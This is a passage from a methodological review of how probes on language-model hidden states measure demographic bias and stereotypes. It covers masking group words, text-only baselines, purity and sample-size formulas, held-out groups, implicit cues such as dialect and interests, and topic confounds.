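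In many languages, word endings reveal gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German résumés, replaces pairs such as "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau", the male and female words for a merchant, with one neutral form. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023) point out in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* that Slovak verbs and adjectives also agree in gender. A Slovak sentence can therefore reveal someone's gender even if it contains none of the kinds of words on an English list.

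The software should mask multiword terms before the single words they contain. If it masks "gay" first, "Gay Pride" becomes "[group] Pride", which still points to the group. It can also mask words that don't refer to a group, since "black" can describe coffee and "Christian" can be a first name. Reading a sample of the masked texts is the simplest way to find both kinds of error.

#### Choosing what to put in the gap

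In the sentence "My neighbour is an elderly woman who collects stamps", deleting the group words leaves "My neighbour is an who collects stamps", which is ungrammatical. A placeholder gives "My neighbour is an [group] who collects stamps", which keeps the structure but contains a string that the model has rarely seen in such a position. A neutral noun gives "My neighbour is a person who collects stamps", which is ordinary English. This also requires changing "an" to "a", because "an" would be a small clue that the missing word began with a vowel.

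Deletion does less harm when the group word only modifies another noun. In an example from *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection* (Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023), "this Mexican neighborhood" becomes "this neighborhood".

A placeholder can bring back the shortcut it was meant to remove. In the earlier worked example, 80% of stereotypical sentences and 20% of the others named group A. If the remaining sentences name no group, the placeholder appears only in the sentences that used to contain A, and a probe can still score 80% by detecting it. "Person" has the same problem if it rarely occurs elsewhere in the data. Researchers should count how often the replacement appears under each label. If the counts differ, they can limit the comparison to sentences that originally named some group.

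#### Retraining the probe or testing the old one

The model has to process the edited text from the start. Leaving the hidden state at "women" out of the average is not enough, because attention may already have carried information about the word into later hidden states.

Testing the old probe on these new hidden states measures how much it relied on the group words. Training a new probe on them measures how well the rest of the text predicts the label. Suppose "elderly" and "pension" both help to predict a writer's age, and "elderly" is the better clue. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will rely mainly on "elderly". It might score 85% on the original texts and 60% on the masked ones, while a new probe trained on the masked texts learns to use "pension" and scores 78%. The hidden states still predict age without the group word, but the old probe could not use most of the remaining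 information.

The old probe can also fail if adding the same placeholder to every text shifts all the hidden states in one direction, so that they fall on one side of the probe's cut-off. Accuracy then drops to 50%, but AUC stays high if the probe still ranks the texts correctly.

#### Deleting random words for comparison

Removing words from a text can lower a probe's score, whatever the words mean. To estimate this effect, the researcher removes the same number of other words from each text and retrains the probe, then repeats the test with several random selections. These words should match the group words in frequency and, if possible, in part of speech, because deleting "she" removes a sentence's subject, while deleting "very" hardly changes the sentence.

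Suppose, with invented figures, that removing the group words lowers the score from 85% to 76%, while removing the random words lowers it only to 83%. Then about two of the nine points lost come from general damage to the text, and the other seven come from the loss of the group words.

### Comparing four scores

Masking changes the accuracy of both the probe and a simple text-only baseline. The most informative design therefore has four cells, with each classifier trained and tested on the original text and again on the masked text. This makes Garg's comparison with a floor once for each version of the text, because masking changes the floor. The accuracies below are invented, and chance is 50%.

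| Pattern | Probe, original | Baseline, original | Probe, masked | Baseline, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall to chance | 85% | 84% | 52% | 51% |
| Both stay high | 85% | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| The probe's lead grows | 85% | 80% | 76% | 60% |
| The probe's lead disappears | 85% | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| The baseline is always at chance | 85% | 51% | 51% | 50% |

When both fall to chance, the group words alone explain the original score. The probe's 85% is then no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the mention of a group. The model may still represent more, but it is impossible to tell from these data.

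When the probe and the baseline both still score high after masking, other words predict the label, as the attribute words are likely to do in StereoSet. Because the baseline matches the probe, the probe's high masked score is not evidence that the model represents stereotypes. The next step is to control for those other words.

A claim about the model gets the most support when the probe's lead over the floor grows. In the original text, the group words raised the floor to 80%, which left the probe little room to exceed it. Masking lowers the floor to 60%, and the probe's lead grows from 5 points to 16. With a ceiling of 100%, its share of the headroom rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Masking probably lowers the ceiling too, since some sentences become ambiguous. If people could label only 90% of the masked sentences correctly, the probe's share would be 16/30, or 0.53. The lead could still come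 from the meanings of individual words, which n-grams capture poorly.

If the lead disappears, the probe was using the group words in a way that the baseline could not. It might have combined the group with the trait, or recognised rare names, such as those in CrowS-Pairs, that the baseline had not seen in training. To tell these apart, a researcher can replace every term for a group with one common name instead of masking it. If the baseline then rises to 85%, recognising the names was enough to explain the lead.

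The four sentences about maths and listening produce the last pattern. The evidence in that case is the probe's 34-point lead on the original text, and the fall after masking does not weaken it.

### Gender in scrubbed biographies

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), an early test on ordinary prose, showed that a short word list can miss a lot. The researchers collected 397,340 English biographies from the web to study how classifiers predict people's occupations. They made a second version of each biography by deleting the person's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

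They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. Because nurses are more often women and surgeons more often men, they sampled 1,000 biographies of each gender from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation alone could not predict gender. A bag-of-words classifier reached 65.5% accuracy and a recurrent neural network 68.2%, where chance is 50%. Although neither classifier is a probe of a language model, a gender probe on the same scrubbed text would have to exceed a baseline like this 65.5%.

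The neural network gave the most attention to the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Most people would call these group words, or close to it, so some of the remaining accuracy reflects an incomplete list and not subtle differences in how men and women write. If the other biographies gave no clue, 31% of biographies would have to contain a decisive word to produce 65.5% accuracy (31% plus half of 69%). That seems a lot for such words, so other clues probably contributed.

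Extending the list can remove relevant information about a person's work. For example, a biography may mention "women" because its subject treats or studies women. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted how strongly every word correlates with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained occupation classifiers on full and scrubbed biographies. The network trained on scrubbed biographies gave more attention to "women" than the one trained on the full text, which suggests that it used substitutes for the missing pronouns. When tested on full biographies, it also gave a lot of attention to "she", although the word was absent from its training data. They attribute this to the word vectors, which allow a network to apply what it has learned about one word to a similar one. The same could happen with a probe trained on masked text,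 so researchers need to mask the test texts as well as the training texts.

*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) later reported much higher accuracy on the same kind of text. RoBERTa, trained on biographies without explicit gender indicators, still predicted gender more than 90% of the time. The increase over 68.2% comes from the data as well as from a better model. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), which describes this kind of experiment in detail, started from all of the roughly 400,000 biographies. The full set provides many more examples to learn from, and in it occupation helps to predict gender. A fair comparison would need the balanced sample of 42,000.

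### Swapping in another group

Researchers can also replace one group with another, which keeps the sentence grammatical and gives it a subject. Pikuliak and colleagues did this to check how StereoSet measures bias. StereoSet compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical word in the same sentence:

score = log p(stereotypical word) − log p(anti-stereotypical word).

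A positive score counts as a stereotypical preference. Pikuliak and colleagues calculated it for the original sentences and for control versions about another group. For example, the control for an item about whether women are "lazy" or "diligent" is the same item about men. They swapped the gender items by hand and used ten randomly chosen replacements for each race and profession. They also wrote 142 Slovak items about the stereotype that men are more competent than women.

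RoBERTa preferred the stereotypical word in 71% of the gender items and in 64% of the control versions, where the stereotype should not apply. For race, the figures were 61% and 58%. The table covers RoBERTa for the English items and SlovakBERT for the Slovak ones.

| Items | Correlation between original and control scores | "Stereotypical" items that score even higher for the control group | Average original score minus control score (95% interval) |
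|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.95 | 39% | 0.18 ± 0.07 |
| Race | 0.92 | 43% | 0.10 ± 0.01 |
| Profession | 0.88 | 30% | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Slovak gender | 0.97 | 47% | 0.04 ± 0.04 |

The correlations imply that the score depends mainly on the two attribute words and hardly on the group. Word frequency explains part of this. In the English items, the stereotypical word tends to be more common, and the difference in frequency correlates with the score (0.28 to 0.41).

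However, the control scores are lower on average, and for the three English sets the difference is clearly above zero. The models seem to treat the groups differently, but much less than the raw scores suggest. Pikuliak and colleagues therefore propose the difference in the last column as a better measure of bias.

A similar check on CrowS-Pairs was more troubling. Adding a negation, as in "Women aren't weak", should reverse the stereotype, but RoBERTa's average preference for the sentence about the disadvantaged group barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.28. Both averages are too uncertain to show a preference, but the scores of individual pairs before and after negation correlated at 0.87, so something other than the stereotype must have determined most of each score.

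These experiments use a model's word probabilities, but the same calculation works with a probe's scores. A researcher would subtract the probe's score for the anti-stereotypical sentence from its score for the stereotypical one, then subtract the same difference for a control group. A linear probe that only adds up evidence from separate words would get about zero, because "dirty" contributes equally whichever group the sentence names. For a stereotype about a particular group, this is a more direct test than masking.

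### When only some texts name a group

Masking removes group words from every text. Many sentences in ordinary text have no group words to begin with, and this alone can greatly lower a probe's score. Hai and Li (2026) measured the effect and derived a formula for it in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*

The study covered gender, race, religion and age. For each, it used 340 minimal pairs, built from templates about professions, traits and activities, that differed only in the group marker, such as "man" and "woman" or "young employee" and "elderly employee". It also used 680 neutral versions with "person" or "individual" in the same contexts. A logistic regression probe used the averaged hidden states of a middle layer to identify which of the two groups the text named. The six models were BERT, four sizes of GPT-2, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

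When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. Hai and Li then built datasets of 300 sentences in which only 30% had a marker, and the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

The models were the same in both tests, so the fall cannot mean that they encode less about the groups. Neutral sentences made up 70% of the data and had random labels by design, so no classifier could predict their labels, however good the model.

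The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Each attribute has only eight pairs of markers, which recur across the 340 contexts, so the probe saw the markers during training even though the test contexts were new. A word-count classifier would almost certainly score 1.000 as well. These results are about mentions of a group, despite the term "bias probes" in the title.

#### The purity law

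The share of texts that carry an explicit group marker is a dataset's purity, α. AUC compares one text from each class. Both texts have a marker with probability α², exactly one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and neither does with probability (1 − α)². The highest possible AUC averages over these cases:

AUC_max(α) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

Here s is the distance between the two groups' hidden states, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that both groups have the same spread and that neutral texts lie midway between them.

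When s is large, both Φ terms approach 1 and the formula becomes

AUC_max(α) = 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2.

At α = 0.3, this gives 0.755. A probe that detects every marker ranks a pair correctly unless both texts are neutral, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases. Its ranking is then random and wrong half the time, so it ranks 24.5% of all pairs incorrectly and the other 75.5% correctly.

The measured AUCs fell 0.03 to 0.08 short of this maximum, which Hai and Li attribute to training the probe on few examples. They also measured s from the fully marked sentences and used it to predict the AUC at nine levels of purity. The median error across the 24 combinations was 0.015. Nonlinear classifiers usually did worse, as one would expect if the missing markers limited the AUC.

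An AUC of 1.000 can hide large differences between models, because any separation s above 4 gives an AUC of at least 0.997. The separation ranged from about 8 for gender in Qwen to 40 for age in GPT-2 XL. Templates inflate s, which fell by roughly half or more when a language model paraphrased some of the sentences. The AUC for gender in Qwen then dropped to 0.984.

The formula also gives the amount by which an incomplete word list can raise a probe's score. Suppose masking misses a decisive group word in 10% of texts and the rest contain no clue. A probe can reach an AUC of 0.595 from the missed words alone. An AUC near 0.60 on masked texts is therefore poor evidence of subtle information until someone has checked those texts for missed words.

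#### How many texts a null result needs

A probe that does no better than chance may simply have had too few test texts. On n texts with equal classes, the AUC of an uninformative probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 100 texts this is 0.058, so an AUC of 0.55 is well within the range of chance. To detect a signal reliably, a study needs at least

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 (AUC_max − 0.5)²).

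For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real signal, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. The table applies Hai and Li's formula to a model with large s.

| Texts with a group marker | Highest possible AUC | Test texts needed with one held-out set | Test texts needed with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | 32 | 62 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 230 | 450 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 870 | 1,700 |
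| 2% | 0.520 | 5,300 | 10,300 |

Below these sizes, a null result provides almost no information about the model. Cross-validation, which rotates the test set through the data, needs more texts because its scores vary more than the simple formula predicts. In Hai and Li's simulations with no signal, a test that ignored this extra variation gave false positives 7% to 11% of the time instead of 5%. Treating five random re-splits of the same data as independent raised the rate to between 22% and 37%.

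These sizes are low estimates because they assume the best possible probe. On synthetic data, trained probes needed a purity 2 to 2.5 times higher than the theory predicts. At low purity, that implies roughly four to six times as many texts.

Hai and Li also give a shorter formula, n ≈ (2.05 (z₁ + z₂)/(sα))², but it holds only when s is small. With s = 10 and 10% purity, it gives 26 texts, compared with 230 in the table. Every s they measured on the template sentences was above 8, so data like theirs require the longer formula.

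#### Stereotypes in the neutral sentences

Neutral sentences cannot help the probe when their labels are random, and classifiers trained on those labels stayed at chance in all 72 tests. But in real data, a sentence without a group word may still suggest a group. Hai and Li tested this with 160 neutral sentences about 16 professions. They labelled each sentence by whether its profession is mostly male, such as carpenter, or mostly female, such as nurse.

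The gender probe trained on the marked sentences separated the two kinds of profession in these neutral ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. Its training sentences had paired every profession with both a male and a female marker, so the probe could not have learned the association from its labels. The direction that separates "man" from "woman" in the hidden states therefore also partly separates "carpenter" from "nurse".

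The evidence is interesting, but the sample is smaller than it seems, because ten sentences about nurses are not ten independent tests. If each of the 16 professions counts once, the standard deviation of chance scores is about 0.15, so a score of 0.87 is 2.5 standard deviations above chance and 0.69 is only 1.3.

A new probe trained directly on the neutral sentences scored 1.000 in every model, but it only had to memorise 16 profession words and their labels. Although the test sentences used new combinations of profession and template, the same professions could also appear in the training sentences. The score therefore does not establish Hai and Li's conclusion that the hidden states fully encode occupational stereotypes. Holding out whole professions would be a fairer test.

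Finally, they made the neutral labels follow the stereotype with probability 0.75. As the share of marked sentences approached zero, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. Masking can have the same result in real data. A nurse's biography still contains "nurse" after "she" is masked, and a probe for gender can use that word.

### Does masking spoil the sentence?

A probe may do worse after masking just because the edited text is unnatural. The comparison with random words measures this effect, and replacing the group words with neutral nouns reduces it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting names and pronouns from the biographies left the accuracy of their occupation classifiers roughly unchanged, which is some evidence that the effect is small.

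Comparing deletion with replacement helps check whether the group term itself caused a classifier's decision. In an example from Vargas and colleagues, a hate-speech classifier flagged a sentence about people who disregard marchers in "Gay Pride parades", but not the same sentence with "Christmas parades" or with "parades" alone. Deletion might have changed the decision by damaging the text, but "Christmas parades" is natural English, so the group term is the likelier cause.

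A more serious objection is that masking removes the group that the stereotype is about. "Women can't drive in the rain" becomes "People can't drive in the rain", which is not a stereotype about any group, yet the dataset still labels it as one. If a probe classifies the masked sentence as non-stereotypical, the researcher counts a correct answer as an error. No placeholder solves this. Having annotators relabel the masked sentences would show how many of the original labels still apply.

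Removing explicit statements of a writer's group is a reasonable test of the claim that a model infers the writer's age or gender, because the model is supposed to infer the attribute from the rest of the text. For a claim about stereotypes, replacing the group words is a better test than masking them. Scores on masked text mainly show which words predict the dataset's labels, and they cannot show whether the model connects a group with a trait.

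Replacement also requires careful editing. Vargas and colleagues used 300 pairs based on CrowS-Pairs. In one pair, "a black rapper" becomes "a white singer", which changes the profession as well as the race. When they translated the pairs into Brazilian Portuguese, they replaced "Muslim" with a reference to Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion, to suit the local context. They also count a classifier as biased if it labels the two versions of a sentence differently. That makes sense for hate speech, where the same insult should usually get the same label whoever the target is. But a stereotype probe should often label the two versions differently, so researchers have to decide the correct label for each new sentence before testing the probe on it.

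## Tests on unseen groups and on text that never names the group

Masking removes the group that a stereotype is about, so a low score on masked text is hard to interpret. Two other designs leave the sentences intact but avoid group words that the probe saw in training. A held-out-group test trains the probe on some social groups and tests it on others. An implicit-cue test uses text that signals a group only through dialect, writing style, topic or habits.

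Tests on held-out groups can support the claim that a model represents stereotypes, because stereotypes can also be about groups missing from the probe's training data. Tests on implicit cues can support the claim that a model infers a writer's group, because the text doesn't state it. Neither test can show whether a model registers which group a text mentions, because a probe cannot learn to name a group missing from its training data, and implicit text mentions no group.

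### Training on some groups and testing on others

Suppose a probe is trained on stereotypes about women, Muslims and elderly people, then tested on sentences about Mexicans and lawyers. A rule such as "Muslim means stereotype" no longer helps. If the probe still separates stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences, it must be using something the groups have in common. That could be a general representation of stereotyping, but there are simpler explanations.

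Words such as "dirty" and "violent" can mark stereotypes about several groups, so a probe that detects unpleasant words will also work on groups absent from its training data. A text-only baseline with the same split shows how much these words contribute. The researcher can also keep the test descriptions out of the training data.

A text-only baseline would not detect another shortcut, which is to always pick the sentence about the disadvantaged group in CrowS-Pairs. If a model's hidden states share a direction for disadvantaged groups, a probe trained on the other categories could apply this rule to religions absent from its training data, and it would be right in 94.3% of the religion pairs. A word-count classifier would score close to 50%, so the probe would beat it by about 44 points without representing any stereotypes. The same rule would score only 60.7% on the gender pairs, so a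 large gap between the probe's religion and gender scores would be a warning sign that it relies on this shortcut.

A crossed dataset avoids both problems. The earlier design pairs each of ten groups with each of ten statements, and each statement is a stereotype about one group. The probe trains on the 64 sentences formed from eight groups and their eight statements. The other two groups and their statements give four test sentences, two of them stereotypical, with the same structure as the four sentences about maths and listening. No single word predicts the label, and the probe was not trained on any of the test groups or statements. To succeed, it has to use what the model has learned about which statement goes with which group.

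Four sentences are too few to support a conclusion, so the researcher would repeat the test for all 45 pairs of groups. The resulting 180 test cases are not independent, because each group appears in nine pairs. Confidence intervals should therefore treat the group as the unit, which means a study needs many groups.

A probe can fail on held-out groups even if the model represents stereotypes about them. The model might represent stereotypes about religion and gender along different directions, in which case a linear probe trained on one would not work on the other. The failure would rule out only a shared direction that this probe could find.

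Tests on held-out groups appear to be rare in stereotype research. Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained on 80% of the rows in their question-answering dataset and tested on the other 20%, so the same groups can appear in both the training and test sets. Yu and colleagues came closer in their work on blame by holding out whole types of setting.

### From stated identities to stereotyped interests

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran an unusually well-controlled test of implicit cues. They point out that Chen and colleagues' user-attribute probes were trained on synthetic conversations that convey the user's group mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. A probe trained on such text can learn from its labels to associate clothing design with "female", even if the model under study doesn't make that association.

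Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore trained their probes only on one-line introductions. Some state a group, as in "Hi, I'm a teenager", and others give no information. The probes then classified conversations in which the user says nothing about their identity. Over six rounds, the user asks about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. The researchers collected most of these items from 141 social science articles.

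The study covers three chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) and 13 groups within four attributes: age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. On the introductions, the probes reached 100% accuracy in cross-validation. This means little because the introductions reuse the same templates and group words, so a word-count classifier would probably do as well. Testing the same probes on the longer conversations is more informative. The table gives the share of conversations in which the probe predicts the group that the interests suggest, with the share for neutral interests in brackets.

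| Group that the interests suggest | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 99% (7%) | 25% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Hispanic | 89% (0%) | 54% (0%) | 5% (0%) |
| Black | 87% (28%) | 13% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| White | 26% (8%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Women | 93% (36%) | 20% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Men | 72% (61%) | 11% (0%) | 11% (2%) |
| Teenagers | 42% (0%) | 20% (0%) | 1% (0%) |
| Children | 100% (100%) | 95% (90%) | 36% (1%) |
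| Low socioeconomic status | 86% (77%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

A word-count classifier trained on the introductions could not produce these increases, because it would never have seen "miso soup". The link between the soup and the group has to come from the language model. The increases are therefore better evidence than a high score on Chen and colleagues' conversations, where a text-only baseline does equally well.

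However, only the increases are meaningful, because Gemma's probe labels every neutral conversation as a child's and assigns 96% of them to a man or a woman, although the user has revealed nothing. Long conversations evidently shift the hidden states in ways that cause a probe trained on one-line introductions to misclassify them. Llama's probe mostly predicts "no information" for neutral conversations, except on age, so its smaller increases are easier to trust.

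OLMo's zeros don't show that the model failed to infer the user's gender, because the probe often misses gender even when the user states it. Neplenbroek and colleagues also ran conversations in which the user states a group and then discusses neutral topics. After six rounds, the probes still recovered the stated gender in 94% of conversations with Gemma and Llama, but in only 44% with OLMo.

#### Interests that contradict the stated identity

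In a further set of conversations, the user says they belong to one group and then shows interests associated with another. The table gives some of the results after six rounds.

| Model | Stated group | Interests suggest | Probe names stated group | Probe names suggested group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Black | Hispanic | 24% | 74% |
| Gemma | White | Asian | 32% | 68% |
| Gemma | Non-binary | Female | 37% | 60% |
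| Gemma | Male | Female | 56% | 41% |
| Llama | White | Asian | 43% | 54% |
| Llama | Female | Male | 55% | 39% |
| Llama | Male | Female | 61% | 29% |
| OLMo | Male | Female | 42% | 0% |

In Gemma, the group suggested by the user's interests outweighed the stated one whenever the user was white or non-binary, and whenever the interests suggested an Asian or Hispanic user. Stated age and socioeconomic status mostly outweighed the suggested ones. In Llama, gender stereotypes had the most consistent effect. The high figure for white users with interests stereotyped as Asian needs to be corrected for the baseline, because Llama's probe labelled 25% of white users as Asian even when their interests were neutral.

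The OLMo result shows why both columns matter. When men had female-associated interests, the share whom the probe labelled correctly fell from 81% to 42%, but it never labelled them as women. The fall in accuracy alone would suggest stereotyping, when in fact the probe only failed to detect the stated gender.

#### Steering with the probe's weights

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes to change the models' behaviour. They multiplied a probe's weights for one group by a constant and added the result to the hidden states in ten layers. Among non-binary users with male-associated interests, Gemma rated "non-binary" the most likely gender in none of the conversations before steering towards the stated group and in 98% afterwards. Averaged over the conflicting stereotypes, every model rated the stated group most likely in more than 77% of conversations after steering, whichever group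 was stated.

Steering towards "no information" did not remove the stereotypes. When users with Hispanic-associated interests asked Llama for things like a story about their culture, mentions of the group in its answers rose from 34% to 42%.

One explanation is that the probe's weights represent the vocabulary of the introductions as well as the model's view of the user. When the researchers steered Gemma strongly towards "male", a story about the user's hobby broke down into repetitions of "son", one of the nine nouns that stood for men in the probe's training data. Adding such a direction would push a model towards words for a group, and the direction would have no equivalent for "no information".

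### Gendered style and sign-off names

In *It's How You Ask*, Katherine Van Koevering and Anjalie Field compared writing style with names as signals of gender. They took real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version uses features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I". The other uses the more direct language that linguists associate with men. Each request also asks the model to sign off with a common male or female name.

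Probes on Llama 3.2 3B identified the style with an accuracy of 0.988 and the gender of the name with 0.717. The models answered requests in the female-associated style with less formal text that was easier to read, while the gender of the name had no significant effect on any measure. Van Koevering and Field conclude that models encode both cues but that only style influences the output.

The probe scores only weakly support that conclusion. The experiment used the ten most common names for each gender, so a word-count classifier would identify the name's gender almost perfectly, and 0.717 is well below that. The probe averaged hidden states over the whole request, which dilutes a single name but not a style that affects many words, so the gap between the scores may come more from the averaging than from the model. The comparison also appears to combine two models, since the probes used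 Llama's hidden states while the tests of how names affect output used GPT-4.

The style score has no text-only baseline. Hedges alone would help a word-count classifier a lot, because the emails averaged 9.0 hedges in one style and 3.3 in the other. The instructions for the female-associated version also asked for more pronouns, including "she" and "her", so some of this supposedly implicit text contains group words. Human raters also found that version less realistic (3.35 against 4.33 out of 5), which gives a probe another way to tell the two versions apart.

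The probes scored at chance on the lookup vectors, before the first layer, which suggests a technical problem. Averaging those vectors should preserve the difference in hedges, so a linear probe should do much better than chance. The probes may have read a single position where every prompt has the same token, instead of the average.

Van Koevering and Field describe names and style as sharing a representational space because both probes peak at the fifth layer. But probes can read two properties from the same layer along unrelated directions, and Van Koevering and Field suggest elsewhere that this is the case here. Training a probe on names and testing it on style would settle whether the two share a direction. Without that test, the score of 0.988 shows that a probe can detect a style, but it doesn't show that the model has inferred that the person is a woman.

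### Dialect with the meaning held constant

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) is the behavioural precedent for these experiments. Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked for predictions about the writers. The texts contained no other cue to race.

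In one version of the experiment, the Standard American English texts are translations of the African American English ones. Both texts have the same meaning, so any difference in the predictions must come from how the writer expresses it. In the other version, the texts also differ in meaning, which is closer to ordinary speech but allows topic to affect the predictions. Dialect affected the models' decisions about employment and criminal justice.

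Matched texts would also improve a probing study, but the study would still need a transfer test. A probe trained to separate the two dialects can learn a few grammatical forms, as a word-count classifier would. Training the probe on stated racial identities and testing it on the matched texts would show whether dialect moves the hidden states in the same direction as a statement of race.

### Finding cues that do not name the group

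An implicit-cue test needs cues that people recognise but do not simply rename the group. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for finding such cues. The benchmark covers age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status, and replaces labels such as "Muslim" with statements such as "Person A prays namaz".

Vedula and colleagues began with ConceptNet, a large database of everyday associations, and retrieved up to 500 terms for each demographic category. They removed terms that name the group or have an obvious family or category relationship to it, such as "father" for men. This left 140 candidates. Annotators read each one in a sentence and wrote down the group that came to mind, if any. The researchers kept the 60 cues with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). No cue for race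 passed, so they dropped race.

They also removed questions answerable directly from a cue. If a cue for old age describes how a person walks, a question about who walks faster no longer tests a stereotype. They also ran controls with irrelevant statements, such as that a person has a blue pen.

The benchmark measures models' answers, not their hidden states. When the context did not contain enough information to answer, eight open-weight models correctly said so 87% of the time on average if the text named the groups, but only 27% of the time if it used implicit cues. With irrelevant statements, they were right at least 93% of the time, so the unusual format does not explain the drop.

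The agreement filter has a drawback for probing because it favours cues that almost everyone connects with one group, and these are the cues most like group words. "Is homeless", for example, comes close to stating that someone is poor. A researcher who trains a probe on such sentences would need to keep some cues out of the training data entirely, because otherwise the probe could memorise all 60 cues.

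### Different cues give different answers

Even a well-chosen cue is only one way of signalling a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared explicit statements, first names, dialect and earlier conversations with real people. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models. They also asked the models to infer the user's race. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

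| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

These figures may understate what the hidden states contain, because Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models almost never named a group when users asked about their own identity, even where the probe detected one. However, OLMo never inferred a Black user from dialect, even though dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. A difference in output between dialects is therefore not enough to show that a model has inferred race.

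Tonneau and colleagues also measured how each cue changed the answer to each request, and correlated these changes. The changes correlated at about 0.66 on average between different cues for the same group, and at 0.98 between Black and white users when the kind of cue was the same, so the kind of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions.

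Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, report much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. They correlate the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, whereas Tonneau and colleagues first subtract the answer the model gives without any cue.

The two studies agree on differences between groups. Weeber and colleagues pooled results from seven models and looked for significant differences by age, gender or race in 24 comparisons for each cue. They found differences in 20 comparisons when the user stated the attribute, in 9 when the cue was a real conversation history, and in 1 when a name appeared in the system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message). Another cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of the nine conversation-history comparisons.

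A probing study that uses one cue can support conclusions about that cue only. For example, a probe trained on stated identities may fail when the cue is a person's name but still succeed when the cue is a hobby.

### Is the probe reading the topic?

An implicit-cue test might replace one lexical shortcut with another, because mentions of hobbies, hedges and dialect forms are also words. A probe could rely on topic, for example, since the topics people discuss correlate with their demographics. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, women and people with more education talked about travel more often. Topic, sentiment and other features of the text also predicted differences in the models' advice far better than the models' inferences about the user did.

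A probe trained on real conversations labeled by gender can learn to associate travel with women. A probe trained only on explicit statements of gender cannot, so if it also works on text that never mentions gender, that partly answers the objection that the probe has only learned such associations from its training data.

Success on text that never names the group does not show that the model has linked the group to the user. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, compared sentences in which someone shops at a cosmetics store with sentences in which someone walks past one. Walking past is weak evidence of a person's gender, but across nine models it shifted answers about the person's gender towards the stereotype 73% as much as shopping there did. In four models without chat training, the corresponding figure for predicting "she" or "he" as the next word was 81%. Most of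 the effect therefore came from the presence of the store rather than what the person did.

The same could be true of Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes. There is a hint of this in Hai and Li's test on neutral sentences about professions, where the AUC of their gender probe was highest in Qwen2.5-7B (0.873) and second highest in BERT (0.818). BERT is not a chatbot and has no user to form a view of, so an association between words is the likelier explanation for BERT's result.

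Several checks could separate these possibilities.

In Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations, the interests always belong to the user. A control version could attribute the interest to someone else, such as a neighbour who loves miso soup. If the probe still labels the user as Asian almost as often, it is responding to the mention of miso soup. If it returns to "no information", that is much better evidence that the model has inferred something about the user.

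Researchers can control for topic by sampling equal numbers of men and women within each topic. For example, if women wrote 70% of the conversations about travel and men wrote 70% of those about football, with equal numbers of conversations on each topic, a probe that detected only the topic would score 70%. On a matched sample it would score 50%, so any accuracy above that would have to come from something else. The Community Alignment Dataset, one of the sources that Tonneau and colleagues used, makes matching practical because different people in it respond to the same opening prompts. The matched score is a low estimate of what the model infers, since a model may legitimately infer something from a user's choice of topic.

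Researchers can hold out types of cue by training a probe on stated identities and testing it separately on names, dialect, hobbies and real conversations, or by training on several types and testing on the remaining one. A direction that represents the user's group should work for more than one type of cue. Pooling the test results would hide the failures of a probe that works only on hobbies.

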